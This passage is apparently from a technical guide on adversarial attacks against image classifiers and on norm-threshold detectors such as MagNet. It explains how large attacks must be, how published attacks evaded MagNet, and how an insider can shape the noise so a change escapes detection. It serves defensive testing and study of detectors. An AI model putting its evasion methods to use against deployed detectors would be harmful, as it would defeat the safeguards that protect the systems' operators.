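Suppose a clean input has a positive score g. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, so it has to lower the score by at least g to flip the answer. Among all perturbations with the same L2 norm, the one that points exactly against the weight vector w lowers the score most. The smallest successful perturbation therefore has an L2 norm of

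r = g / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the set of inputs with a score of zero.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of s on each of the d input values changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of s‖w‖. That standard deviation equals g when s = r, and the noise then has an L2 norm of about r√d, which is √d times the norm of the attack. Even noise this large flips the answer in only 16% of cases, because the score has to fall by at least one standard deviation. For a 32 × 32 colour image, √d is about 55, so if an attack needs an L2 norm of 0.1, comparable noise has a norm of about 5.5.

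The gap exists because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose every weight is 1 or −1. If an attacker moves each of the 3,072 values by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 30.7. If the signs of the changes are random, the score typically moves by about 0.55. Both perturbations have the same L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, so no threshold on any of those norms can separate them.

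The gap in L1 is at least about as wide. Ignoring the limited range of pixel values, the smallest successful attack in L1 changes only the input value with the largest weight. Its L1 norm is at most r√d, while noise with s = r has an L1 norm of about 0.8·r·d. For the small colour image, the noise is at least 44 times as large as the attack in L1.

### Curved boundaries

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the linear argument applies only if the boundary is nearly flat around the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d factor still holds, up to a constant, when the curvature is small enough. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most sharply bent point. For pure noise on 3,072 values, their proof requires the radius of that ball to be more than 15,000 times the distance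 from the input to the boundary. They could not compute the curvature of a real network, so they drew two-dimensional slices of three classifiers. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where the boundaries of two classes met.

The theorem also covers an attacker who can perturb the input only within a random set of m independent directions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times the minimum for an unrestricted attacker, where d is the input dimension. With 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10, so the perturbation can still be much smaller than noise that has a comparable effect.

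Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. When perturbations were limited to 1% of the directions, they were on average 4% to 10% larger than predicted. These tests support the formula for partial control, but they all used far more than the single random direction that corresponds to noise. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) derived similar bounds for noise itself and found that they accurately predicted the behaviour of deep image classifiers.

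### Predicting attack size from errors under noise

A tester can estimate the size of a successful attack without running one. The method comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The tester adds fresh Gaussian noise to the same image many times and counts the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is then

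r = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is −2.33 for an error rate of 1% and −3.09 for 0.1%.

For example, if the linear classifier misclassifies 1% of copies with noise of s = 0.1, there is a misclassified image at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. The noise has an L2 norm of about 5.54, so a successful attack can be 24 times smaller than noise that is harmless 99% of the time. For the smallest successful attack to be as large as that noise, the classifier's error rate under the noise would have to be below one in 10⁶⁰⁰.

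Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks, using projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, the attack distance was close to the linear prediction. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with a norm of 2.22 caused a particular wrong answer in 0.21% of noisy copies, and the search found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.159, about one-fourteenth of the noise's norm. The formula predicts a distance of 0.115 for that error rate. The paper gives 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%, so one of the two figures is probably an error. For a larger ImageNet image, the noise had a norm of 31.4 and the attack had a norm of 0.189.

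The estimate was least accurate for a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples. That network's errors were farther from the input than predicted. On MNIST, an adversarially trained network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but did no better under noise. The noise test is therefore a quick first check for an ordinary classifier, but it is a poor substitute for attacking an adversarially trained one.

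Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem about Gaussian noise that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of copies with noise of s = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. An attacker can therefore cause an error in those copies by adding a small perturbation to the noise. This would raise the L2 norm of the total change from 5.54 to only about 5.545, while the norm of the noise itself varies by about 0.07 between copies.

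### Measured attack sizes

The *NoiSec* experiments show how small attacks can be in practice. Shahriar and colleagues attacked a ResNet34, a common image classifier, which correctly classified 83.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. For the black-box case, they computed attacks on a smaller network, ResNet18, and tested them on the ResNet34.

| Attack | L2 norm, white-box | Accuracy, white-box | L2 norm, transferred | Accuracy, transferred |
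|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.28 | 39.0% | 0.28 | 81.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.28 | 40.3% | 0.28 | 82.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.28 | 41.0% | 0.28 | 81.7% |
| JSMA (changes the most influential values) | 0.49 | 34.7% | 0.48 | 82.7% |
| C&W (the Carlini attack) | 0.74 | 0.0% | 0.66 | 72.7% |
| Universal perturbation (one for all images) | 2.17 | 26.3% | 1.74 | 48.7% |
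| Backdoor (yellow square) | 2.83 | 6.5% | | |

With full access to the classifier, the three gradient attacks turned about half of its correct answers into wrong ones at an L2 norm of 0.28. With only 250 attacked images per method, the differences among the three are within sampling error. C&W fooled the classifier every time at a norm of 0.74. The universal perturbation had to be much larger because an attacker computes it once and adds it unchanged to every image.

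Shahriar and colleagues trained their autoencoder with noise of s = 0.05, which works out to a norm of about 2.77. The gradient attacks have only a tenth of that norm, and even the universal perturbation is smaller than the noise. The paper does not report the classifier's accuracy under this noise, so the comparison does not show that the noise is harmless. An attack with a norm of 0.28 would also escape the previous section's idealised detector at its most sensitive setting, where an attack needed a norm of about 0.47 to reach the threshold.

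Attacks can be small in L1 too. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the perturbation's L1 norm to 4 and fooled two standard CIFAR-10 classifiers on 89% to 97% of the images that the classifiers had got right. By comparison, the four dead pixels in the previous section have an L1 norm of 6, and the s = 0.05 noise has an L1 norm of about 123.

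Such attacks can succeed without the large changes that an L2 detector running alongside would flag. When Shirian and colleagues limited the change to any single value to 16/255, one of their attacks still succeeded on 92.7% of images, compared with 96.0% without the limit. The attack spread its changes more widely, so its L2 norm fell as well. Their figures imply a median L2 norm of at most 0.42 with the limit, about a seventh of the norm of the s = 0.05 noise. Measuring both norms would not help much against an attacker who keeps both small.

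Larger and newer models can be just as fragile. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions, on 14 image collections. It used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks in which the classifier counts as wrong if any of them succeeds. When the attacks could change each value by at most 2/255, CLIP's accuracy was below 0.1% on all 14 collections. Noise with s = 0.05 has more than six times the L2 norm of the largest such perturbation, whatever the size of the image.

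### How attackers defeated MagNet

These figures come from attacks on classifiers without a detector, and an attacker who must also evade detection may need a larger perturbation. MagNet's history gives an idea of how much larger.

Meng and Chen hoped that an attacker who knew MagNet's design, but not the exact parameters of its autoencoders, would find it hard to produce a working attack. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed otherwise in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained their own copies of the defence, searched for small perturbations that got past the copies, and tested the resulting images on a separately trained MagNet. Unlike Meng and Chen's own tests, the search accounted for both the detectors and the reformer.

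On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on 100% of images with a mean L2 norm of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for an unprotected classifier. On MNIST it succeeded on 99% with a mean norm of 2.25, compared with 1.64. The defence therefore increased the mean norm by about 50% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 perturbation still had only about a sixth of the norm of the s = 0.05 noise. Each attack was targeted, meaning it had to produce a specific wrong answer chosen at random. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer could probably have used smaller perturbations. One weakness of the CIFAR-10 result is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild that version of MagNet from its description, because the published code did not include it.

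An attacker can evade MagNet without knowing it is in use. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed attacks on an unprotected classifier, then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet. They compared C&W, which keeps the L2 norm small, with an elastic-net attack, which keeps a combination of the L1 and L2 norms small and leaves unimportant pixels untouched. On MNIST, C&W evaded the defence at most 10% of the time, while the elastic-net attack evaded it up to 90.2% of the time.

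The MNIST result is relevant to norm thresholds because that version of MagNet had only the L1 and L2 detectors and the reformer. In nine cases out of ten, both norm scores stayed below their thresholds and the classifier still misclassified the image after the reformer had cleaned it. Adding MagNet's two output-comparison detectors cut the elastic-net attack's best success rate to 55.6%, but also lowered accuracy on normal images from 99.1% to 97.8%. Using larger autoencoders without those detectors raised the success rate to 94.3%. Training the autoencoders to minimise absolute instead of squared error did not stop the attack either.

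On CIFAR-10, the elastic-net attack succeeded up to 79.8% of the time and C&W up to 52%. The successful elastic-net perturbations had a smaller L1 norm on average than C&W's (2.88 against 3.68) but a larger L2 norm (0.81 against 0.13).

The CIFAR-10 success rates probably overstate how weak the original MagNet was. Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce its published results. C&W attacks succeeded about half the time against their copy, whereas Meng and Chen had stopped more than 80% of them at every confidence setting. The MNIST comparison is more convincing because the copy stopped at least 90% of C&W attacks on that dataset. However, the MNIST distortion figures are unreliable, because several list an L1 norm smaller than the L2 norm, which is impossible.

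### When a smaller attack stops working

An attacker cannot reduce epsilon indefinitely, because below some size no perturbation reaches the decision boundary. That size differs between images and classifiers, so the success rate falls gradually as epsilon shrinks. *SDM* (2026) measured this decline on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a built-in defence. A strong gradient attack succeeded 99.6% of the time at an L-infinity limit of 24/255 and 31.8% of the time at 4/255. Under an L2 limit, success fell from 99.99% at 3.0 to 36.9% at 0.5.

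A failed attack is weak evidence that epsilon is too small, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports attacks on a face classifier with a privacy defence, at an L-infinity limit of 0.031. The classifier's accuracy was 88.8% under an attack that used only the model's outputs, 0.9% under gradient attacks and zero under the full AutoAttack set. A tester should therefore try several strong methods before concluding that attacks below a certain norm are harmless.

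Adversarial training increases the perturbation size that an attacker needs. *SORA* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against perturbations with different L-infinity limits. The table shows its results under a ten-step gradient attack, apparently with the same limit as in training. The L2 column gives the perturbation's L2 norm when every input value changes by the full limit.

| L-infinity limit | L2 norm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
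|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| 12/255 | 2.61 | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 67.7% | 27.1% |

At a norm of up to 0.87, the attack turned about a quarter of the adversarially trained classifier's correct answers into wrong ones. The unprotected classifier in the NoiSec experiments lost half of its correct answers at a third of that norm. The adversarially trained classifier's accuracy falls below 40% only at norms close to that of the s = 0.05 noise, so adversarial training can make successful attacks large enough for a norm threshold to have some chance of detecting them. But training for larger perturbations also lowers accuracy on clean images, and a stronger attack than this ten-step one would probably cause more errors.

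Results for other hardened models vary widely. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the accuracy of published models under AutoAttack ranged from 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 26% to 64% on ImageNet at only 4/255. The hardened models were also less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same architecture, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 to 20 on ImageNet. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, two adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP averaged only about 17% accuracy under attack at 2/255.

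Training a model against the right kind of perturbation can protect it well. Shirian and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 models, one trained against L1 attacks and the other against several norms. With an L1 limit of 4, the attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time.

An attacker without access to the classifier usually needs a larger perturbation too. In the last column of the NoiSec table, the transferred gradient attacks and JSMA left the ResNet34 within about two percentage points of its clean accuracy. On the network for which Shahriar and colleagues computed them, the same attacks reduced accuracy to between 31% and 36%. A norm of 0.28 was enough to cross that network's decision boundary but rarely the ResNet34's. The universal perturbation, with a norm of 1.74, transferred much better.

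Results from one pair of networks and a set of standard attacks cannot establish a minimum size for transferred attacks in general. The attacks on MagNet don't contradict these results, because Carlini and Wagner, like Lu and colleagues, knew the classifier and needed their attacks to transfer only past the defence. An operator who keeps the classifier secret has some protection against the smallest attacks, but loses it if the model leaks or an attacker can build a close copy.

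### Rounding and physical channels

If an attacker has to deliver the input as an ordinary image file, rounding sets a minimum size for the attack. The file's brightness levels are 1/255 apart, so if the original values already sit on those levels, saving the file erases any change smaller than half a step (about 0.002). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* tests two limits below this minimum, 0.0005 and 0.00001. An attack within either limit could work on numbers fed directly to a model but not through an image file.

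Most of the attacks described above are larger than this minimum. The fast gradient sign attack with an L2 norm of 0.28 moves each value by about 1.3 steps. Rounding would reduce each change to one step and the norm to 0.22, so the attack would be weaker but still present. Rounding would erase the L1 attacks with a norm of 4 if they spread their changes evenly, because each value would move by only a third of a step. But the version with the 16/255 limit concentrates most of its change on roughly 90 values, which move by about 11 steps each on average. Radio receivers and scientific sensors often record finer steps than image files do, so rounding protects them less.

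An attacker who has to work through a printed picture or a camera faces more obstacles. Shahriar and colleagues note that printing, ambient light and camera encoding can alter a perturbation enough to make it fail. Random camera noise is probably a smaller obstacle than any of these, for the same reason that it rarely causes errors by itself. In the linear case, noise with s = 0.05 has an L2 norm of 2.77 but typically moves the image only 0.05 towards or away from the boundary. If an attack stops exactly at the boundary, such noise makes it fail half the time. If the attack goes 0.1 past the boundary, it fails in only about 2% of photographs.

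Blurring, shrinking and heavy compression can do more damage because they systematically remove fine detail, including much of a finely patterned perturbation. They are still not a reliable defence: Meng and Chen cite experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in which many adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. An operator whose inputs pass through a camera should therefore measure the minimum size of a successful attack through that camera, at the resolution and compression the system uses.

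## What a norm threshold can detect when the noise level is known and when it is not

A norm detector can flag an attack much smaller than the noise because it measures the two together. To be detected, the attack must lengthen the residual by more than noise alone makes that length vary, and the operator must know the noise level precisely enough to recognize the increase.

### Noise and attack in one residual

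Suppose the residual contains only noise n and an attack a. This requires an autoencoder that recovers the clean signal perfectly, and input values that never reach the limits of 0 and 1, where clipping would cut off part of both changes. Suppose also that the noise is Gaussian with the same known standard deviation s on each of the d values, and that the attacker chose a without knowing what the noise would be. Then

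‖n + a‖² = ‖n‖² + ‖a‖² + 2 n · a

Squaring both the norm and the threshold simplifies the arithmetic without changing the alarms. The squared norm of the noise plus the attack is ‖n + a‖² = ‖n‖² + ‖a‖² + 2n·a. The ratio ‖n‖²/s² is a sum of d squared independent standard Gaussian values, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives ‖n‖² a mean of s²d and a standard deviation of s²√(2d). The term 2n·a averages zero because the attack and the noise are unrelated. The attack therefore raises the mean by ‖a‖² and increases the standard deviation slightly, to √(2s⁴d + 4s²‖a‖²).

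For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072. If s is 0.05, the squared norm of the noise has a mean of 7.68 and a standard deviation of 0.196. A threshold of 8.14 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The table applies this threshold to attack sizes from the previous section.

| Attack | L2 norm | Mean squared norm with noise | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.68 | 1% (false alarms) |
| Gradient attacks in the NoiSec experiments | 0.28 | 7.76 | 3% |
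| Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet | 0.45 | 7.88 | 10% |
| C&W in the NoiSec experiments | 0.74 | 8.23 | 65% |
| An attack with a norm of 1 | 1.00 | 8.68 | 99% |
| Dense attack, 8/255 | 1.74 | 10.70 | almost 100% |

The detector catches the attack with a norm of 1 in 99% of cases, even though the noise has a norm of about 2.77. The attack's squared norm of 1 is small compared with the noise's average squared norm of 7.68, but large compared with the standard deviation of that squared norm, 0.196. When the noise level is known exactly, an attacker therefore can't always hide by staying below the size of benign noise. The smallest attacks in the table do escape, but they have to be several times smaller than the noise.

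Larger inputs make the detector more sensitive to dense attacks. The detector reaches 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate when the attack's norm is roughly 2.2 · s · (2d)^¼. This threshold grows with the fourth root of d, while the norm of the noise grows with the square root. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the required attack norm is about 2.5, while the norm of the noise is about 19.4. Spread evenly, an attack of that size changes each value by 1.7/255, compared with 4.5/255 for the small image.

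### One threshold for several noise levels

Suppose s varies between 0.045 and 0.06 as the sensor warms up or the light changes, and the operator doesn't know its current value. To keep false alarms at 1% when s is 0.06, the operator has to raise the threshold on the squared norm from 8.14 to about 11.7. The next table shows how the new threshold affects detection of the 8/255 attack.

| Actual s | Mean squared norm, benign | Mean squared norm, attacked | Recall at 11.7 |
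|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 6.22 | 9.24 | almost 0% |
| 0.050 | 7.68 | 10.70 | below 0.01% |
| 0.053 | 8.63 | 11.65 | about 40% |
| 0.055 | 9.29 | 12.32 | 97% |
| 0.060 | 11.06 | 14.08 | almost 100% |

The detector catches the attack when the sensor is at its noisiest and misses it when the sensor is quiet. A threshold set for any one of these noise levels would catch the attack nearly every time at that level. A single threshold does not work for every level because the norm of a quiet input with an attack is hard to tell from that of a noisy input without one.

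Uncertainty about s hides medium-sized attacks that a well-calibrated norm detector could have caught. Most of the smallest attacks escape even when s is known exactly, and attacks much larger than the noise remain detectable even when it is not.

### The SNR wall

Radio engineers met the same problem when they designed receivers that check whether a licensed channel is free before using it. The simplest, an energy detector, adds up the squared samples and compares the total with a threshold. If the noise power is known exactly, it can detect an arbitrarily weak signal by observing the channel for long enough. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) showed that when the noise model is slightly wrong, there is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), called the SNR wall, below which a detector cannot be made reliable however long it observes the channel.

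For an energy detector the wall follows from two requirements. Let the true noise variance lie anywhere between σ²/ρ and ρσ², where σ² is the nominal value and ρ is at least 1. With a very large number of samples, the average squared sample comes arbitrarily close to its mean. To avoid false alarms at the highest noise level, the threshold must be at least ρσ². To catch a signal of power P at the lowest noise level, the threshold must be at most σ²/ρ + P. Both are possible only if

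P/σ² ≥ ρ − 1/ρ

In a norm detector, the samples are the values of the input, and the attack's power P is its squared L2 norm divided by d. The condition then becomes

‖a‖² ≥ d · (s_max² − s_min²)

In the example, the difference between 0.06² and 0.045² is 0.001575, so the attack needs an L2 norm of at least 2.20, equivalent to a change of 10.1/255 in every value. The 8/255 attack is below this minimum. For an input of finite size, random variation raises the norm needed for 99% recall throughout the range to about 2.48.

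Engineers usually state noise uncertainty in decibels. One decibel is a factor of 1.26 in noise power, or about 12% in s. For a nominal s of 0.05, the table gives the smallest dense attack that the detector catches at least 99% of the time, with at most 1% false alarms, at every noise level in the range.

| Uncertainty in noise power | Range of s | 32 × 32 image | Limit for very large inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
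| None | 0.05 | 4.5/255 | 0 |
| ±0.1 dB | 0.0494 to 0.0506 | 5.3/255 | 2.7/255 |
| ±0.5 dB | 0.0472 to 0.0530 | 7.7/255 | 6.1/255 |
| ±1 dB | 0.0446 to 0.0561 | 10.0/255 | 8.7/255 |
| ±2 dB | 0.0397 to 0.0629 | 13.5/255 | 12.5/255 |

Even a ±6% uncertainty in s (third row) removes most of the benefit of a larger image. Going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels lowers the detectable change only from 7.7/255 to 6.4/255. When s is known exactly, the detectable change falls from 4.5/255 to 1.7/255.

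Switching from an L2 to an L1 norm does not change the SNR wall. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (Captain and Joshi, 2017) analyses scores that average the p-th power of the absolute samples, where p = 1 corresponds to an L1 norm and p = 2 to a squared L2 norm. Both requirements on the threshold scale with the same power of the noise level, so p cancels and the wall stays at ρ − 1/ρ. The paper's signal is Gaussian and present in every sample, so the result applies to small attacks spread across the whole input. It does not cover an attack that makes a few large changes, which an L1 score registers less strongly than an L2 score.

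### Finding the wall for a real sensor

*BCI-Walls* (2022) turned the formula into a procedure for brain-computer interfaces, which pick up weak electrical signals through the scalp. The experimenter measures the lowest and highest noise variance in a recording, calculates the wall from them, and compares it with the ratio of the brain signal of interest to the noise. If the ratio is below the wall, averaging for longer will not make the signal detectable. Before training anything, the builder of a norm detector can similarly record benign inputs across the full range of operating conditions, calculate the wall, and compare it with the smallest attack that causes a misclassification.

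The LG G4 phone from the section on false alarms, for example, has mid-grey noise of 0.014 at ISO 100 and 0.039 at ISO 800. A detector that applies one threshold to both settings cannot reliably catch a dense attack below 9.3/255, regardless of the size of the photograph.

If the camera reports its noise parameters with each picture, the expected squared norm of the noise is β₁ times the sum of the brightness values plus β₂ times the number of values. The only remaining uncertainty is the error in the reported parameters. If they give the noise variance to within 5%, the wall at ISO 800 drops to about 3.1/255.

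A builder without such figures has to estimate the noise from readings that the attacker cannot alter, because any attack in the input under test would inflate the estimate and raise the threshold. With 3,072 clean reference values that have the same noise as the input, the smallest attack caught 99% of the time on the small image rises only from about 0.98, when the noise is known, to 1.16. Covered pixels at the edge of a camera sensor are a poor reference for a bright scene because they receive no light and so don't record its shot noise.

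Even when the sensor noise is known exactly, the autoencoder adds its own error. With sensor noise of 0.03 and the reconstruction errors from the earlier example of sky and foliage (0.01 and 0.05 per value), the total variance per value ranges from 0.0010 to 0.0034. The wall is then at 12.5/255, higher than for the phone with an unknown ISO setting. For many image detectors, reconstruction error is probably the larger source of uncertainty. The builder can reduce this uncertainty by predicting the error from the content of the picture, or by setting separate thresholds for plain and detailed scenes.

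### An attack budget as large as the noise

Some researchers use the size of natural noise to decide how large an attack to allow in an experiment. *When cheap gradients fail*, a 2026 paper by Li, Thapa and colleagues, does this for quantum classifiers, where an attacker has to estimate the gradient from repeated measurements of a quantum circuit. In the paper's calculation, a one-step attack needs a number of measurements proportional to the L2 budget times d², where d is the input dimension. This number grows as d² if the budget is fixed and as d^2.5 if the budget is proportional to √d.

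Li and colleagues offer two reasons for a budget of κ√d. One is that it covers any attack that changes each value by at most κ. The other is that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of κ has a typical L2 norm of κ√d, so an L2 detector supposedly cannot tell an attack of that length from benign noise. To support the second reason, they give a threshold that noise exceeds with a probability of at most q:

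s · (√d + √(2 ln(1/q)))

For the small image with s = 0.05 and q = 1%, the formula gives a norm of 2.92, slightly above the 2.85 (the square root of 8.14) from the direct calculation. Because the formula is an upper bound, the actual false positive rate at 2.92 is below 1%, closer to one in 100,000.

The argument is weak because it compares the attack alone with the noise alone. Adding an attack of length s√d to noise with the same norm doubles the mean squared norm, in this example from 7.68 to 15.36, and a detector calibrated for that noise would catch it every time. The argument holds if the attacked input has no noise but the detector must tolerate noise at the full level, as can happen when someone alters a clean digital file and submits it to a system that also accepts noisy photographs. In that case s_min is zero, and the wall formula gives exactly s√d.

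So a budget of that size is justified for a detector whose operator knows only the maximum noise level. If the noise is always present and its level is known, the largest attack likely to escape detection grows only as the fourth root of d, and the number of measurements would grow as d^2.25. The first reason, a limit on the change to each value, doesn't depend on any detector and still supports the paper's budget.

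### A test for a known direction

A norm weighs all directions equally, so it is less sensitive than a test that uses the attack's direction when that direction is known. Suppose the attack always points in the same direction, as with a universal perturbation that the defender has already found. The tester can multiply each value of the residual by the corresponding value of that pattern, scaled to length 1, and add up the products. This score is unaffected by noise in directions perpendicular to the pattern. With Gaussian noise alone, its mean is zero and its standard deviation is s, whatever the size of the input.

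A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33s, and 99% recall requires the attack to lie another 2.33s above it. With s = 0.05, an attack must have an L2 norm of 0.23 to be detected at these rates, compared with about 1.0 for the norm test. On the 224 × 224 image, the required norm is still 0.23, compared with 2.5 for the norm test.

Uncertainty about the noise harms the known-direction test much less than the norm test. If s can be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.06, the smallest perturbation norm the known-direction test can detect rises from 0.23 to 0.28, while for the norm test it rises from 0.98 to 2.48. The difference arises because extra noise raises the average norm of benign inputs, but leaves their average directional score at zero and only widens its spread.

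A defender with a list of suspicious patterns can run one such test for each and raise the threshold to keep the total false positive rate at 1%. The norm required for detection rises to about 0.33 with a thousand patterns and about 0.40 with a million, still well below what the norm test requires. But most attacks compute a new direction for each image, so a fixed list will not contain it.

### An attacker who sees the noise first

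All these results assume that the attacker chose the perturbation without knowing the noise. That is realistic for an attacker who sticks a printed pattern on an object, because the camera adds the noise later. But an attacker who alters the recorded file can inspect the noise first and choose the perturbation accordingly.

Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin call this person an insider in *Can we spot a fake?* (2024). In their model the data are pure Gaussian noise, and the insider may add any vector of at least a given length. If the insider subtracts twice the noise, every value changes sign. The result has the same norm and distribution as the original noise, so no test can tell it from fresh noise. For the small image with s = 0.05, this hides a change with an L2 norm of about 5.5. The norm test catches only longer changes, which always make the result longer than ordinary noise.

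An insider can also hide a shorter change of any chosen length R, using a method described in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024). The possible results of a change of length R form a sphere around the noise vector, and all vectors with the same norm as the noise form a sphere around the origin. The insider picks a random point where the two spheres meet. This point has the same norm as the original noise and a completely random direction, which is what defines Gaussian noise of this kind. The method fails only if the norm of the noise is below R/2. For the length of the 8/255 attack, R/2 is 0.87, and noise with a typical norm of 2.77 practically never falls that low.

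An insider can still evade detection when the allowed changes are restricted. An insider who can change only 12 values can flip the signs of the 12 largest noise values, which hides a change with a norm of about 1.1. Smirnov also considers an insider who must raise or lower every value by the same amount, as the fast gradient sign method does. His formulas imply that, for a step of 8/255 and noise of s = 0.05, no test with a false positive rate of 1% can catch more than about 2.4% of the altered inputs. The norm test catches almost all attacks of that size when their signs don't depend on the noise.

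A fixed step becomes detectable once it is large enough. In *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, Huang (2026) applies the function cos(πx/r) to each value x, where r is the step, and adds up the results. Ordinary noise usually gives a positive total, and a shift of exactly r in either direction reverses the sign of every term. For the small image, the proof guarantees error rates of at most 10% once the step reaches about 16/255. Huang used this test to disprove a conjecture by Mendelson and colleagues about which geometric quantity determines detectability. The test is fragile in practice because it requires the exact step size, and an attacker can avoid the sign reversal by varying the step.

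The insider in these theorems tries to hide a change, not to fool a classifier. If the altered noise has exactly the same distribution as ordinary noise, a classifier that receives a clean image plus this noise makes no more errors than usual. An attack that causes many more errors must therefore differ from benign noise in some way, though not necessarily in its norm.

An attacker can evade a norm threshold with a total change only slightly larger than the one needed to fool the classifier. Suppose the attacker needs a change with a norm of 1 in the direction that fools the classifier, which the detector would normally catch 99% of the time. The attacker can add that change and also shrink the existing noise by about 7%, which leaves the norm of the residual unchanged. The total change then has a norm of 1.02. For a change as large as the 8/255 attack, the noise has to shrink by 22%, and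 the total norm rises from 1.74 to about 1.85. In both cases, the detector raises an alarm no more often than on benign inputs, even if the operator knows s exactly.

To do this, the attacker needs an estimate of the noise, which they can get from the residual if they have a copy of the autoencoder. Shrinking the noise by 7% then means moving the input 7% of the way towards the autoencoder's output. How well this works depends on whether that output stays the same when the input changes. The undetectability proofs also need a symmetry that real residuals may lack. Mendelson and colleagues extend theirs beyond Gaussian data only to values that are independent, symmetric and bounded. The compromise doesn't need this symmetry because it only has to preserve a single number.

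### Pooling many inputs

An attack too small to detect in one input may be detectable across many. If a sensor delivers a stream of inputs, the detector can add up their squared norms and compare the total with a threshold. As the number of inputs N increases, the attack's contribution to the total grows in proportion to N, while the random variation from noise grows only in proportion to √N.

When s = 0.05, the detector catches 3% of gradient attacks with a norm of 0.28 from a single image. If every image carries such an attack and s is known exactly, pooling about 137 images raises recall to 99% at a 1% false positive rate. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures that many in less than five seconds. If the attacker alters only one image in ten, the detector needs about 13,600 images, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the fraction of images altered. The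 alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify the altered images.

Pooling inputs does not move the SNR wall, because a long run of inputs at an unknown noise level is like a single large input at an unknown noise level. An attack with a norm of 0.28 raises the mean squared norm by only 1%. The pooled test can detect this attack only if the operator knows s to within about a quarter of a percent either way, which few sensors outside a laboratory are likely to allow.

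Combining several sensors has a similar limit. Captain and Joshi calculated the walls for three receivers that share a nominal noise level and a threshold, with uncertainties of ±1, ±0.7 and ±0.5 dB. If the signal is equally strong at all three, their formulas give a wall at an SNR of 0.37 when one alarm is enough, 0.32 when two receivers must agree, and 0.33 when all three must. The ±0.5 dB receiver has a wall of 0.23 when used alone with its own threshold. An operator with one well-characterised sensor may therefore do better to rely on it alone than to combine its decisions with those of poorly characterised sensors.

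Pooling is more useful when it supplies information about the noise. If an attacker alters one frame of a video, the 100 frames before it give an estimate of the current noise variance with a random error of only about 0.3%. The detector can then work almost as well as if s were known, as long as the noise and the reconstruction error change little from frame to frame. An attacker who alters every frame from the start contaminates this estimate too.

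A perturbation that stays the same from input to input is much easier to find, because the detector can average the residuals value by value before taking the norm. Averaging shrinks independent noise but leaves the perturbation unchanged, so a constant perturbation with a norm of 0.28 takes about 13 images to detect instead of 137. Averaging also lowers the wall, since the uncertain part of the squared norm falls as 1/N. With s anywhere between 0.045 and 0.06, about 80 images are enough. The sensor's fixed pattern also survives averaging, so the builder has to measure it beforehand and subtract it, or the detector will report the camera's dark shading as an attack.

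## How to test a norm-based detector, and what published tests show

The calculations so far assume Gaussian noise, and most also assume a perfect autoencoder. To find out how a detector will behave in use, a tester has to run it on recordings from the actual sensor, with the gaps that occur in practice, and against attacks of several sizes.

### Benign recordings and real gaps

The tester first collects untampered inputs in every condition in which the detector will run, including day and night, cold and warm sensors, and quiet and busy networks. The recordings should come from days that the builder did not use for training or for setting the threshold. In his plant study, Blakely set thresholds on the detectors' training data, which he lists as a limitation. An autoencoder usually reproduces its training data more closely than new data, so a threshold set this way probably produces more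 false positives in use than the test suggests.

The tester should report the false positive rate for each condition separately. A detector with a rate of 0.1% on 95% of its inputs and 18% on the other 5% has an overall rate of about 1%, even though almost one input in five raises a false alarm when conditions are bad.

To test the effect of missing data, the tester can take a complete recording, delete readings according to a loss log from the live system, fill the gaps with the live system's software, and run the detector on both versions. Any extra alarms in the filled version come from the gaps. Using a loss log reproduces long gaps, which random deletion would rarely create.

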